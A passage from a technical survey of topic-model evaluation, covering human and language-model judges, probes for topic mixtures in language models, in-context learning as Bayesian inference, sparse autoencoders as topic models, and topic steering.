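None of these tasks requires people to name a topic, so everyone might find the words related but describe them differently. For example, a list of medical words could mean "healthcare" to one political scientist and "medical research" to another, and these labels would lead to different conclusions about what a politician's donors had paid for.

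Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a test that follows the way researchers actually use topics:

1. Each person reads 15 top words and seven documents that are typical of one topic, and writes a label for it.
2. The person sees seven other documents, chosen to cover the range from large to small shares of the topic, and rates how well each one fits the label, from 1 to 5.
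3. The person ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the label.

Researchers tested LDA, BERTopic and a neural model called CTM (the contextualised topic model, not the correlated topic model) on about 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US congressional bills. For each collection, they took eight topics from each model, and at least three people judged each topic.

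One LDA topic from the bills had the top words "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card". People and a language model wrote labels for it, including "Individual Protection Laws" and "Labor Laws and Protections". These overlap, but a bill about credit card fees fits only the first. Hoyle and colleagues measured whether people who had each written their own label then gave the same documents similar ratings, not whether the labels were worded similarly. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

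| Source of the topics | Agreement on fit, Wikipedia | Agreement on fit, bills |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Groups based on Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | – |

The last row shows that people can do the task consistently when a group of documents has a single subject. Agreement was lower but reasonable on the Wikipedia topics, and weak on the bills for every model. People tended to give different labels and ratings to topics that were too broad or covered several themes. The figures varied so much between topics that Hoyle and colleagues advised against using them to rank the models.

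The same ratings test whether a topic's label fits its documents. If it does, documents with a larger share of the topic should get higher ratings. People's ratings agreed with each other more closely than with the models' shares. LDA's shares matched the ratings better than CTM's, and CTM's matched them better than BERTopic's. On several topics, BERTopic gave larger shares to documents that people rated lower. BERTopic first puts each document in a single group, so it can give too small a share to a relevant document that it has put in another group. LDA sometimes made a different mistake, assigning a document entirely to one topic because no other topic suited it better.

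NPMI had no useful relationship with any of these results. Its rank correlations with the human scores for each topic were between −0.18 and 0.01. This is a stronger criticism of NPMI than the one from 2021, when it at least correlated weakly with judgements of word lists.

The people in this test were crowdworkers with university degrees, not researchers studying Congress. Specialists might agree more on the bills, or notice distinctions that the crowdworkers missed.

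### Language models in place of people

Unlike NPMI, a language model can read words and documents. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2023), Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues gave language models the rating and intrusion tasks. The models' answers correlated with human judgements more strongly than the existing automatic scores did. The correlation was stronger for ratings than for intrusion. In their review of this work, Hoyle and colleagues called the evidence mixed because the older scores did better in some cases. They also objected that both tasks involve only the top words.

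In *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues score topics and documents together by comparing the words a topic model gives for a document with the words a language model gives for it. But a good match between the two sets does not show that a topic has one subject.

*ProxAnn* takes its name from a "proxy annotator", a language model that goes through the same steps as the people, from writing a label to judging the documents. To test whether it could replace a person, Hoyle and colleagues estimated the probability that it agreed with the other annotators at least as well as a randomly chosen person did. For ratings of single documents, the probability was 52% to 67% for the larger models, but only 22% to 30% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

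Language models were less successful at ranking whole topics from good to bad. On Wikipedia, their best rank correlation with the human order was 0.48, using the document ratings. One person's order had a correlation of 0.41 with the other people's, so there was little agreement for a language model to match. A language model also stands in for only one annotator, so its ratings don't capture disagreement among several people, which is one of the best signs of a poor topic.

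### The topic judge

NPMI has another limitation, which is that it can't compare models with different vocabularies. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, needed such a comparison because their "mechanistic" topic models count features from a sparse autoencoder instead of words. They developed a test called topic judge, which works like a tournament:

1. Pick a random document and two topic models.
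2. Take the one or two topics with the largest shares in the document from each model, and write them either as a list of words or feature descriptions, or as a one-sentence summary.
3. Ask the language model GPT-4.1 which set better captures the general meaning of the document, including its emotion and style. It may declare a tie.
4. Repeat this 100 times for every pair of models, then turn the wins and losses into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players.

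With eight models there are 28 pairs, so each dataset required 2,800 comparisons. The Elo scores average 1500, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A) / 400))

where E_A and E_B are their scores. On a collection of short stories, the mechanistic version of LDA scored 1813 and ordinary LDA 1545 when topics appeared as lists. The difference of 268 points means that the mechanistic version should win about 82% of the time.

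A mechanistic model came first in 14 of 16 tournaments across eight datasets and both ways of presenting topics. The advantage was largest for Reddit comments, poems and short stories, where the texts were short or their themes abstract.

To check GPT-4.1's judgements, Zheng and colleagues recruited 68 people with at least a bachelor's-level education in English. Each person ranked the topics of five randomly chosen models for each of ten documents, and Zheng and colleagues computed Elo scores from these rankings in the same way. The rank correlation between the human scores and GPT-4.1's was between 0.76 and 0.95 in the four conditions, which were Wikipedia articles and poems, each with topics as lists and as summaries.

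This is far better agreement than NPMI achieved, but each correlation compares the order of only eight models, and people checked only two of the eight datasets. The correlations are also weak evidence of agreement on single documents, since errors can cancel out over 100 comparisons. For summaries of topics from poems, people ranked BERTopic first and GPT-4.1 ranked it fourth. The gaps between models could also differ in size. For lists of topics from poems, the best model would beat the worst 94% of the time by GPT-4.1's scores and 82% of the time by the human scores.

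The topic judge tests whether topics fit documents, and the same experiment also measured whether their words belong together, with GPT-4.1 doing the rating. The results for the five models that describe topics by words, on Wikipedia, are in opposite orders:

| Model | Average rating of the word lists (1 to 3) | Elo score from people, topics as lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 2.97 | 1338 |
| Dirichlet-VAE | 2.93 | 1383 |
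| FASTopic | 2.89 | 1387 |
| LDA | 2.83 | 1529 |
| Embedded Topic Model | 2.72 | 1550 |

The ratings are all high and close together, so their exact order may not matter much, and for poems the two orders were nearly the same. But on Wikipedia, a model could produce excellent word lists and still assign them to articles they described badly, possibly because a narrow topic makes a tidy list but fits few articles. BERTopic also did better on words than on documents elsewhere. Philosophy students found its intruder words most easily, but of the three models that Hoyle and colleagues tested in *ProxAnn*, its topic shares agreed least with people's ratings of the documents. This is a reason to be cautious about coherence scores for language model features, which *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* uses to compare its topics with those of other methods.

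A win in the tournament means only that one set of topics was better than another. One test document was Walt Whitman's poem about a live-oak growing alone in Louisiana. The word-based model produced a list about trees and another about the seasons. The mechanistic model's descriptions included emotional connections and companionship, but also farming practices and "instances of humor or comedic elements in the text", so a researcher using them to count humorous poems would have wrongly included this one. GPT-4.1 still chose the mechanistic model's topics because they captured the poem's theme of friendship and solitude, although it noted that some of the descriptions were irrelevant.

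The way a topic is presented can also change the result. For the bills in Congress, ordinary LDA scored 1763 and the mechanistic version 1571 when topics appeared as lists, so ordinary LDA should win about 75% of the time. When one-sentence summaries replaced the lists, the scores were 1578 and 1638, and ordinary LDA's chance of winning fell to 41%. The topics and their shares in each bill were the same in both tournaments. GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries as well as judging the tournaments, so it was partly judging its own labels.

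## Do language models contain topic mixtures?

Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text, without building in topics or providing topic proportions in the training data. Several researchers have argued that these models still learn to compute something like θ, the topic proportions of LDA, because predicting the next word well depends on what the document is about. Some test this by training probes on a model's activations, and others show mathematically that a training objective matches inference in a topic model.

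### Predicting a word by inferring a mixture

De Finetti's theorem guarantees a hidden θ behind any infinite exchangeable sequence of words. Writing the theorem for n + 1 words and dividing by the probability of the first n gives

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(xₙ₊₁ | θ) p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθ

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words so far. In a topic model, Bayesian inference makes this prediction by finding the posterior of the topic mixture θ given those words, then averaging the next word's probability over it. A perfect predictor of exchangeable words therefore makes the same predictions as someone who infers the mixture.

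In the toy collection, with both values of α equal to 1, every word has probability 0.25 at the start of a document. After "goal match", the expected share of sport is 72%, so the next word is "goal" with probability 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.34 and "vote" with probability 0.16. Subtracting 0.05 from 0.34 and dividing by 0.4 recovers the 72%. With more topics, solving a set of linear equations gives the shares, provided that no topic is a linear combination of the others. So a network that predicts LDA documents perfectly has to contain the expected topic shares, even if only in its output probabilities.

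A language model's hidden state need not contain the whole posterior. After "goal vote", the expected share of sport is 50%, as it was before the first word, and the prediction for the next word is also the same. But the two words are evidence of a mixed document, so another "goal" would raise the probability of "goal" to 0.29, compared with 0.30 if it were the document's first word. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can look back at all the earlier words, so it can work out this difference when it matters instead of storing it.

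Real text is not exchangeable, but Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep de Finetti* that the formula should still hold approximately for topics, because a document's topics depend little on its word order. They also extended it to models such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. BERT must use the same posterior for every hidden word in a passage, while a model that reads from left to right updates its posterior after each word. They therefore wanted to see whether BERT would recover topics less well.

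### Probing networks trained on LDA documents

Zhang and colleagues first generated 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each from an LDA model with five topics and a 1,000-word vocabulary, so the true topic mixtures were known. They trained a small left-to-right transformer and a small BERT from scratch on these documents. Then they froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict a document's topic proportions from its embedding, the network's numerical representation of the document. A simple probe matters because a powerful one might infer the topic proportions itself.

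The table shows how often the largest predicted topic matched the document's true largest topic. Higher values of α give more even mixtures, in which the largest topic is harder to pick out.

| α | Transformer | BERT | LDA | Word vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 83.6% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| 0.8 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 82.6% | 80.9% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 46.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The transformer came within 4 to 9 percentage points of LDA, which has the advantage of being the right kind of model for these documents. BERT did much worse than the transformer on the two harder settings. The transformer's 70.5% accuracy at α = 1 understates how well it recovered the whole mixture, since its probe put about 15% of a document's share on the wrong topics, the same as LDA.

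The last column is a problem for this reading. It gives the results of a method that uses no language model and learns one vector per word together with the probe, directly from the true topic proportions. This method beat the transformer in every setting. Topic proportions can evidently be read from the individual words, so the transformer's embedding might only record the words, with the probe computing the proportions from them.

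Zhang and colleagues tested this by generating five collections from five different topic models, training a left-to-right transformer and a BERT on each, and probing every network on every collection. If an embedding only recorded the words, a probe could recover the topics of any collection from it. The transformers did well only on documents from the topic model they were trained on, and BERT showed the same pattern more weakly. The left-to-right transformers had therefore kept the information relevant to their own topics and lost much of the rest. This is the paper's best evidence that the mixtures came from training on word prediction and not from the probe.

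### GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT on real text

Real documents have no known true mixture, so Zhang and colleagues used LDA's estimate as the target. They fitted LDA to about 18,000 newsgroup postings and to a large set of Wikipedia articles, then trained probes on the embeddings of language models that others had trained on ordinary text. The percentages again measure how often the probes and LDA agreed on the largest topic.

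| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | Wikipedia, 20 topics | Wikipedia, 100 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 62.4% | 43.1% | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 62.6% | 43.3% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| BERT (110 million) | 56.3% | 38.6% | 84.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 13.8% | 58.1% | 32.9% |

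The last row is the control, a GPT-2 with random weights. A probe on it still found the main topic of 58% of the Wikipedia articles, where uniform guessing among 20 topics would find 5%. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, which a probe can use. Training accounts for the gap between this row and the others, about 29 points for GPT-2 on Wikipedia and 34 on the newsgroups.

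Llama 2 has more than 50 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2 and predicts text far better, but it scored about the same. Either the smaller model already held all the topic information that LDA's labels can measure, or the labels are too noisy to show a difference. Within GPT-2, however, Zhang and colleagues did find a link between prediction and topics. They probed the embedding at 100 positions in the newsgroup postings and found higher accuracy where perplexity was lower, even after controlling for position and for how predictable the whole document was.

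They acknowledged that a particular LDA model is unlikely to match the topics the network itself uses. The problem is worse when the data do not identify a unique set of topics. In the archive with the two words "goal" and "vote", several pairs of topics fitted every document perfectly. Each document's share under one pair was a linear function of its share under any other, so a linear probe that can read one set of shares can read them all. The probe's success shows that the network separates documents along the right line, but it gives no reason to prefer the topics that LDA happened to return.

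Later models score higher on a related task. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed language models that refine many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. Topic probes reached 79.1% in a model with 124 million parameters and about 95% in two models with 7 and 8 billion. They did best in late layers, while sentiment probes peaked earlier. Zhang and colleagues had found that early and late layers held topic mixtures equally well. The two studies used different labels and kinds of model, so the disagreement may have several causes.

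Embeddings can also supply topics directly. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (2026) fitted a neural topic model to embeddings of Reddit posts and compared the groups it found with the forums where the posts had appeared. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, LDA, which uses word counts, scored 0.42. Embeddings from two sizes of language model scored only slightly higher, at 0.45 and 0.49. Fine-tuning raised those scores to 0.58 and 0.63.

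### Quantities that a predictor needs

The theory predicts that a network should hold the information needed to predict the next word, and that there is no reason for it to hold anything else. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, tested this on sequences from a hidden Markov model, where a hidden state changes from one word to the next and determines which words are likely. Word order matters in such sequences, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply, but the best predictor still uses a posterior, here over the next hidden state.

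A linear probe on a small transformer found the most probable next state 90.8% of the time. The posterior changes with the next word, and a probe for the old posterior in the new embedding succeeded only 66.6% of the time. In another test, the data were points scattered inside one of 784 possible rectangles, and the hidden variable was the rectangle. The probe identified it 87.3% of the time after 20 points and 99.5% after 50.

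Zhang, Li and Griffiths also checked whether the network was simply memorising its input. With sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve, a probe could recover the mean and spread of the first ten numbers from the embedding of the tenth. A probe could also recover the tenth number perfectly, but the first nine only roughly. The embedding had therefore kept a summary of the sequence without the exact values of most of its numbers.

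*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on artificial sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes only two per process. The transformers used approximately two-dimensional spaces at right angles to each other, one per process, even when they had room for many more dimensions. This arrangement is closer to the separate units of a topic model than anything in the Deep de Finetti experiments, where the division into topics came from the probe.

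But small transformers don't always compute the exact posterior. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) found an internal coordinate in 45 trained networks that recorded the direction of the evidence but not its amount. In the toy collection, such a coordinate would be the same after one sport word as after two, even though the expected share of sport should rise from 63% to 72%.

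### Prompts and hidden concepts

The same formula may also explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its input without being trained on that task. For instance, a model given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" continues with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, much as it infers the concept behind an ordinary document. Here the concept might be "short biographies", in which a nationality usually follows a name.

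In their model, each training document has one concept, which sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model. A prediction averages over the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each example in the prompt multiplies the odds of a wrong concept against the right one by some factor. If that factor is a half, ten examples reduce the odds to about a thousandth of their starting value, and the right concept dominates the average. But prompts join examples in ways that ordinary documents rarely do. A biography rarely goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such join adds misleading evidence. Xie and colleagues proved that prediction becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, provided that the evidence within each example outweighs the error from the joins. Longer examples help to meet this condition.

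They then trained networks on about ten million artificial words from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and reached 85% for a 16-layer transformer in the setting with the smallest vocabulary. It did not rise when the training data contained only one concept, or when the transitions between words were random. The networks also failed on concepts absent from the training data, so they were choosing among familiar concepts and not learning new ones. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) sets up the corresponding test for topics, training a one-block transformer on documents from a fixed set of topics and testing it on documents from 16 new ones.

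Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, applied the idea to real language models and called them implicit topic models. A "topic" here is a task and its format, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. For each task they added ten new tokens to the vocabulary of GPT-2 Large and adjusted only the embeddings of these tokens, until the model performed the task well when the tokens were placed before an input. They then chose the four examples after which the model gave these tokens the highest probability, and used them as the prompt.

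The chosen examples raised accuracy by 12.5% relative to random ones, on average over eight text classification datasets and eight GPT models. The gain disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced the learned tokens with random tokens. Examples chosen with the small model also helped much larger models. On 200 school mathematics problems, examples chosen with a 7-billion-parameter model raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%, while examples chosen for their similarity to the question raised it to 78.1%.

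This is good evidence that the learned tokens contain information about the task, but weaker evidence that the models infer a hidden variable, because any method that recognised clear, typical examples might choose equally well. Wang and colleagues noticed that the best examples for film reviews were longer and more complex, which suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gain.

### Whether the inference is Bayesian

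*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) describes a test that could refute the theory. The model draws a word from its own prediction, adds it to the text and predicts again. If the model is Bayesian and treats the observations as independent given θ, the new prediction must equal the old one on average. This is the martingale property, and a system without it cannot be Bayesian in this sense. In the toy collection, "goal" starts at 0.25. Half the time the first word is a sport word, which raises the probability of "goal" to 0.30, and otherwise it is a politics word, which lowers the probability to 0.20, so the average is still 0.25.

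Such a system must also ignore the order of its examples, but the transformers of Xie and colleagues did not. Their accuracy varied by 10% to 40% across all 24 orders of the same four examples. Wang and colleagues found that order seldom mattered for the examples they had selected, so how much it matters depends on the prompt.

Researchers still disagree about how serious these departures are. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defends the Bayesian account with a theory of generalisation, while *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts it only on average. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats it as a working assumption and extends the formula to large models, where concepts form during training and a prompt then calls them up. *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels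 from Language Models* (2026) instead trains an ordinary topic model to match the words that a language model predicts for each document. The topic model gives explicit word lists and document shares, which the language model doesn't provide. This method could produce useful topics even if the Bayesian reading were wrong, so its success wouldn't settle the dispute.

### Information that is present but unused

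A probe can show that activations contain information about topics, but not that the rest of the network uses it. The clearest case is the GPT-2 with random weights, where a probe found topics even though the network had learned no way of using them. In a trained network, one direction in the activations may track how much of a text is about sport because later layers rely on it, while another may track it only because sports reports tend to contain certain words. A probe will use either direction, or a blend of the two, to lower its error.

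*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes classical probing, which tests whether activations correlate with a property, from causal probing, which tests whether changing the activations changes the property and the model's next word. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls such interventions an important check on the validity of a probe's findings.

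*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests whether a model uses the directions that probes find, and reports that probes trained without a penalty on their weights favour directions that fail. One test concerned the birth years of people in Llama 2. If the model uses a direction for birth year, replacing one person's value along it with another's should move the predicted decade towards the second person's. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the hidden states of Markov models in Qwen3-1.7B, using the same eight dimensions to read a belief and to replace it. The Deep de Finetti experiments and the 2024 study of what embeddings should hold include no such test. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models use their concept representations, but for inferring a concept from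 a few descriptions, not for the topics of documents.

### Sparse autoencoders as a topic model

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata start from a training objective instead of a probe. Their sparse autoencoder receives a document's embedding D and rebuilds it from a few features. Training minimises

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + τ Σ aₖ

where W holds one direction for each feature, a holds the features' activations, and no activation is negative. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges for every unit of activation. Girrbach and Akata set out to show that minimising this sum finds the most probable hidden variables in a version of LDA for embeddings, which they call a continuous topic model.

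| | LDA | Continuous topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Draw topic proportions θ | Draw topic proportions θ |
| Length | Choose the number of words | Choose the number of contributions |
| Topic | Draw a topic for each word | Draw a topic for each contribution |
| Output | Draw a word from the topic | Draw a direction near the topic's own direction, and a strength |
| Document | Count the words | Add up the directions times their strengths, plus some noise |

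The derivation needs three assumptions:

1. Each document has a huge number of tiny contributions. If ρ is their average number and r the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution from which their strengths come, then ρ grows without limit and r shrinks to zero, while ρ × r approaches a fixed number κ (kappa).
2. The contributions from one topic all point in exactly the same direction.
3. Once θ is known, the total strengths of the different topics are independent.

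Topic k receives about ρθₖ contributions. Gamma amounts with the same rate τ add up to a Gamma amount whose shape is the sum of their shapes, so the topic's total strength has shape about ρθₖ × r, which becomes κθₖ in the limit. The document's total strength s then has a Gamma distribution with shape κ and rate τ, and the realised topic shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters κθₖ.

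If κ is large, the realised shares are close to θ, and the embedding is D = sWθ plus noise. Calling the product sθ the activations a gives the autoencoder's reconstruction, Wa. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + τs + (1 − κ) log s + Σ (1 − αₖ) log θₖ

With κ = 1 and every αₖ = 1, both logarithmic terms vanish. The proportions θ add up to 1, so s is the sum of the activations, and the remaining terms are the squared error plus the L1 penalty.

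Suppose that sport and politics are perpendicular directions, a document's embedding is 2 along sport and 0.3 along politics, σ² is 1 and τ is 0.5. The penalty subtracts 0.5 from each value, stopping at zero, so the minimum is at activations of 1.5 for sport and 0 for politics. The activations therefore represent the document as entirely about sport, although politics made up 13% of the original total.

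### Gaps in the derivation

The realised shares match θ only if κ is large, but the L1 penalty appears only if κ is 1, so the algebra can't give both at once. Take a document whose true mixture is half sport and half politics. With κ = 100, the realised share of sport typically falls within about five percentage points of 50%. With κ = 1, one of the two topics supplies more than 90% of the strength in about 41% of such documents. The activations would then reflect the particular draw and give little information about θ.

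The result also depends on the choice of variables. The formula gives the most probable θ and s, whereas an autoencoder outputs a. Converting the probability density to a adds (K − 1) log s to the loss, where K is the number of features. This term falls without limit as s approaches zero, so with κ = 1 the most probable activations would be zero for every document. Setting κ equal to K cancels the term and restores the L1 penalty, but in an autoencoder with 3,072 features this is a very different assumption about how documents are generated.

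Many current autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active instead of using an L1 penalty. Girrbach and Akata relate them to the same model by replacing the first assumption with a hard limit on the number of active topics. They compare this to a document with few contributions, which is the opposite of the limit in the first derivation. The exact solution would require searching all combinations of active topics, and they interpret the encoder as an approximation to that search.

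These problems might be repairable, but even a perfect derivation would show only that one can read the objective as inference in a topic model. The lasso, the regression that Blei and McAuliffe compared with supervised LDA, also minimises a squared error plus an L1 penalty, and nobody interprets its coefficients as topic shares. The same objective can be applied to the activations of a network with random weights, which did not arise from a mixture of themes. To show that real activations did, one would have to test the model's assumptions on them, for example by checking whether the strengths of different features are independent. Many features depend on the random seed, which is already a reason to doubt that real activations arose this way.

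### The results of the SAE topic model

Girrbach and Akata also built a working topic model, SAE-TM. Because a feature is a direction rather than a list of words, they added two steps after training. They first learned a word distribution for each feature by maximizing the probability of the documents' words given the activations. A fixed background distribution accounted for 30% of the probability, so the features' distributions did not have to cover common words. They then grouped the 3,072 features into 50 to 500 topics by the meanings of their words. Changing the number of topics does not require retraining the autoencoder.

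They compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models on five text collections, ranging from 18,846 newsgroup postings to nearly 1.2 million tweets. A language model, Phi-4, did the word intrusion task and rated from 0 to 100 how well each topic's top 20 words belonged together. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between topics' word lists. The table shows averages over the five collections for SAE-TM and three of its strongest competitors.

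| Model | Intruders found, 50 topics | 500 topics | Coherence rating, 50 topics | 500 topics | Diversity, 50 topics | 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-TM | 54.3% | 40.5% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 3.67 | 3.57 |
| TSCTM | 44.6% | 21.7% | 69.8 | 17.7 | 3.87 | 3.70 |
| CombinedTM | 40.9% | 31.8% | 70.2 | 50.8 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| AVITM | 38.7% | 31.1% | 69.1 | 59.6 | 3.36 | 3.13 |

On average, SAE-TM had the most coherent topics at every size. Its lead over the next-best model was wider with 500 topics than with 50 on the coherence rating, but slightly narrower on word intrusion. It came second in diversity, behind TSCTM, which gives extra weight to rare related words. On the newsgroups, though, CombinedTM beat SAE-TM at word intrusion with 200 topics or more (48% to 39% with 300 topics). CombinedTM's low average is partly due to the tweets, where its topics were nearly all alike and its intrusion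 score was no better than guessing.

On three image collections, with words taken from captions written by another model, SAE-TM again had the highest coherence. With 50 topics, its intrusion score was 42.6%, barely ahead of CombinedTM's 42.3%, and several models had more diverse topics. Girrbach and Akata also used it to describe 177,897 Japanese woodblock prints by period. Domestic scenes were most common between 1780 and 1804 and declined afterwards, while landscapes and buildings became much more common in the twentieth century. A historian could use these results as a summary without accepting the derivation.

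The comparison left out BERTopic and LDA, the model that inspired the theory. It also can't test the derivation, because the scores depend on the document embeddings, the word distributions and the grouping as well as on the autoencoder. Someone who regarded the features as merely convenient directions could run the same steps.

The test most relevant to mixtures measured whether the topics fitted their documents. For each document, Phi-4 judged the relevance of one topic that SAE-TM had marked as active and one that it had marked as inactive. Its judgements matched SAE-TM's 66.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the best competitor, AVITM, and 50% for guessing. For active topics alone, the figures were 38.3% for SAE-TM and 29.0% for AVITM, so Phi-4 rejected most of the topics it saw that SAE-TM had marked as active. Girrbach and Akata attribute this to active topics often being broad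 and hard to recognise. They also acknowledge that a feature's strength doesn't always match the importance of its theme, and that an autoencoder may also produce "topics" from the information about sentiment, length and style in embeddings.

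## Does changing a hidden unit change the text as its label says?

If a hidden unit deserves the label "sport", turning it up should make a text more about sport. Stable topics, agreement among readers and accurate probes don't test this, because they all use unaltered data.

### Two ways to build the same table

Suppose every document has a single word and a single topic, and sport and politics are equally likely. The toy topics then give each combination this probability:

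| | goal | match | vote | tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| Politics | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

We can build this table by drawing a topic and then a word from it, which gives "goal" with sport a probability of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. We can also draw a word and then a topic given that word, which gives 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Both procedures give every cell the same probability, so we can't tell from the documents, however many we have, which one produced them.

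They disagree once somebody interferes. Suppose a person sets the topic or the word by hand and leaves the rest of the procedure alone:

| | Topic first | Word first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "goal" when we observe that the topic is sport | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "goal" when someone sets the topic to sport | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Probability of sport when we observe "goal" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of sport when someone sets the word to "goal" | 0.5 | 0.9 |

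If the word comes first, it is already there when someone sets the topic, so changing the topic has no effect on it.

The arrow in LDA shows only the order in which the model multiplies its probabilities. Reading it causally requires the further assumption that changing the topic would change the words. The "bidirectional" causal interpretation that Xing and colleagues gave their harmonium requires the same kind of assumption.

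Nobody can run the test on a newspaper archive. An editor can tell a journalist to write about sport, but that changes the journalist's instructions, not the θ of a model fitted years later.

### Changing a unit inside a network

A language model is different because it computes its output from its activations in a known order. A researcher can stop at one layer, change the activations, and let the remaining layers run. If the input and weights stay the same, the change caused any difference in the predicted words.

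For example, a network might have two internal numbers that are both 1 in texts about sport and 0 in all others. The next layer multiplies the first number by 3 to get a score for "goal" and doesn't use the second. Raising the first from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of "goal" against an unaffected word by e³, or about 20, while raising the second does nothing. Because the two numbers are equal in every text, observing their values can't show which one affects the output, but changing each one separately can.

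In these experiments, researchers often push an activation far beyond the values it takes on ordinary text, so the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works. A change in the output shows that a direction can influence the text, but it doesn't show that the network relies on that direction.

### Steering with topics

The mechanistic topic models of Zheng and colleagues, which did well in their topic judge tournaments, come with a way of running this experiment on a whole topic. The LDA version works as follows:

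1. Run each document through the language model Gemma 2-9B, and count the tokens on which each feature of a sparse autoencoder is strongly active. "Strongly" means above the 80th percentile of the feature's nonzero activations.
2. Discard features whose descriptions concern grammar, programming, formatting and the like, as well as very common ones. About 8,750 of some 16,000 features remain. Without this step the topics were poor.
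3. Fit LDA to these counts, so that a topic is a probability distribution over features.
4. Add up the directions of all the features, weighted by their probabilities in the topic, and scale the sum to length 1.

The result of the last step is the topic's steering vector, s. Zheng and colleagues measure the activations a from a fixed baseline, remove whatever part of them already points along s, and put back a chosen amount λ (lambda):

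a_steered = a − (a · s) s + λ s

Suppose a topic consists of two perpendicular features, "match results" with probability 4/7 and "team names" with probability 3/7. The steering vector s is then (0.8, 0.6). If the activations are 3 along the first feature and 1 along the second, then a · s = 3, and removing the component along s leaves (0.6, −0.8). With λ = 10, the steered activations are (8.6, 5.2). With λ = 0, the procedure only deletes the topic.

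Zheng and colleagues made this change at every layer and every token, although the features came only from layer 10. The experiments can therefore show that the direction affects the text, but not where in the network it does so.

### Three experiments and a sports topic

To test relevance, Zheng and colleagues generated a set of texts for each topic, half of them steered at strengths from 10 to 50 and half unsteered. The language model GPT-4o mini then picked the text that best matched the topic's one-sentence summary. Picking at random would yield a steered text half the time. For the LDA version, GPT-4o mini picked a steered text in 84.4% of comparisons for Reddit comments and 98.9% for bills in Congress, and the other six datasets fell in between.

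This is a fairly easy test. An unsteered text could be about anything (one was about a Star Wars film), so it was easy to beat. Also, only one of the steered texts had to win for the result to count as a success.

The table follows one topic that the LDA version found in Wikipedia articles. The topic's summary described achievements and statistics in college and professional sports, and the prompt was "A text about". The perplexities are averages over all the Wikipedia topics, and the last column covers all eight datasets.

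| Strength λ | What the sports example was about | Perplexity | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 6.24 | 8.2% (all unsteered texts together) |
| 10 | The history and customs of a place | 6.43 | 2.8% |
| 20 | A WhatsApp message about COVID-19 | 7.04 | 8.4% |
| 30 | The NBA draft | 7.72 | 17.9% |
| 40 | An NBA All-Star Game | 9.23 | 28.0% |
| 50 | A college basketball player | 13.03 | 34.5% |

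The text turned to sport only at a strength of 30. All three sports texts were about basketball, which the summary doesn't mention. Three texts are too few to show that the direction stands for basketball, but they are what one would expect if it did. A judge asked only to pick the most relevant text would still have chosen them.

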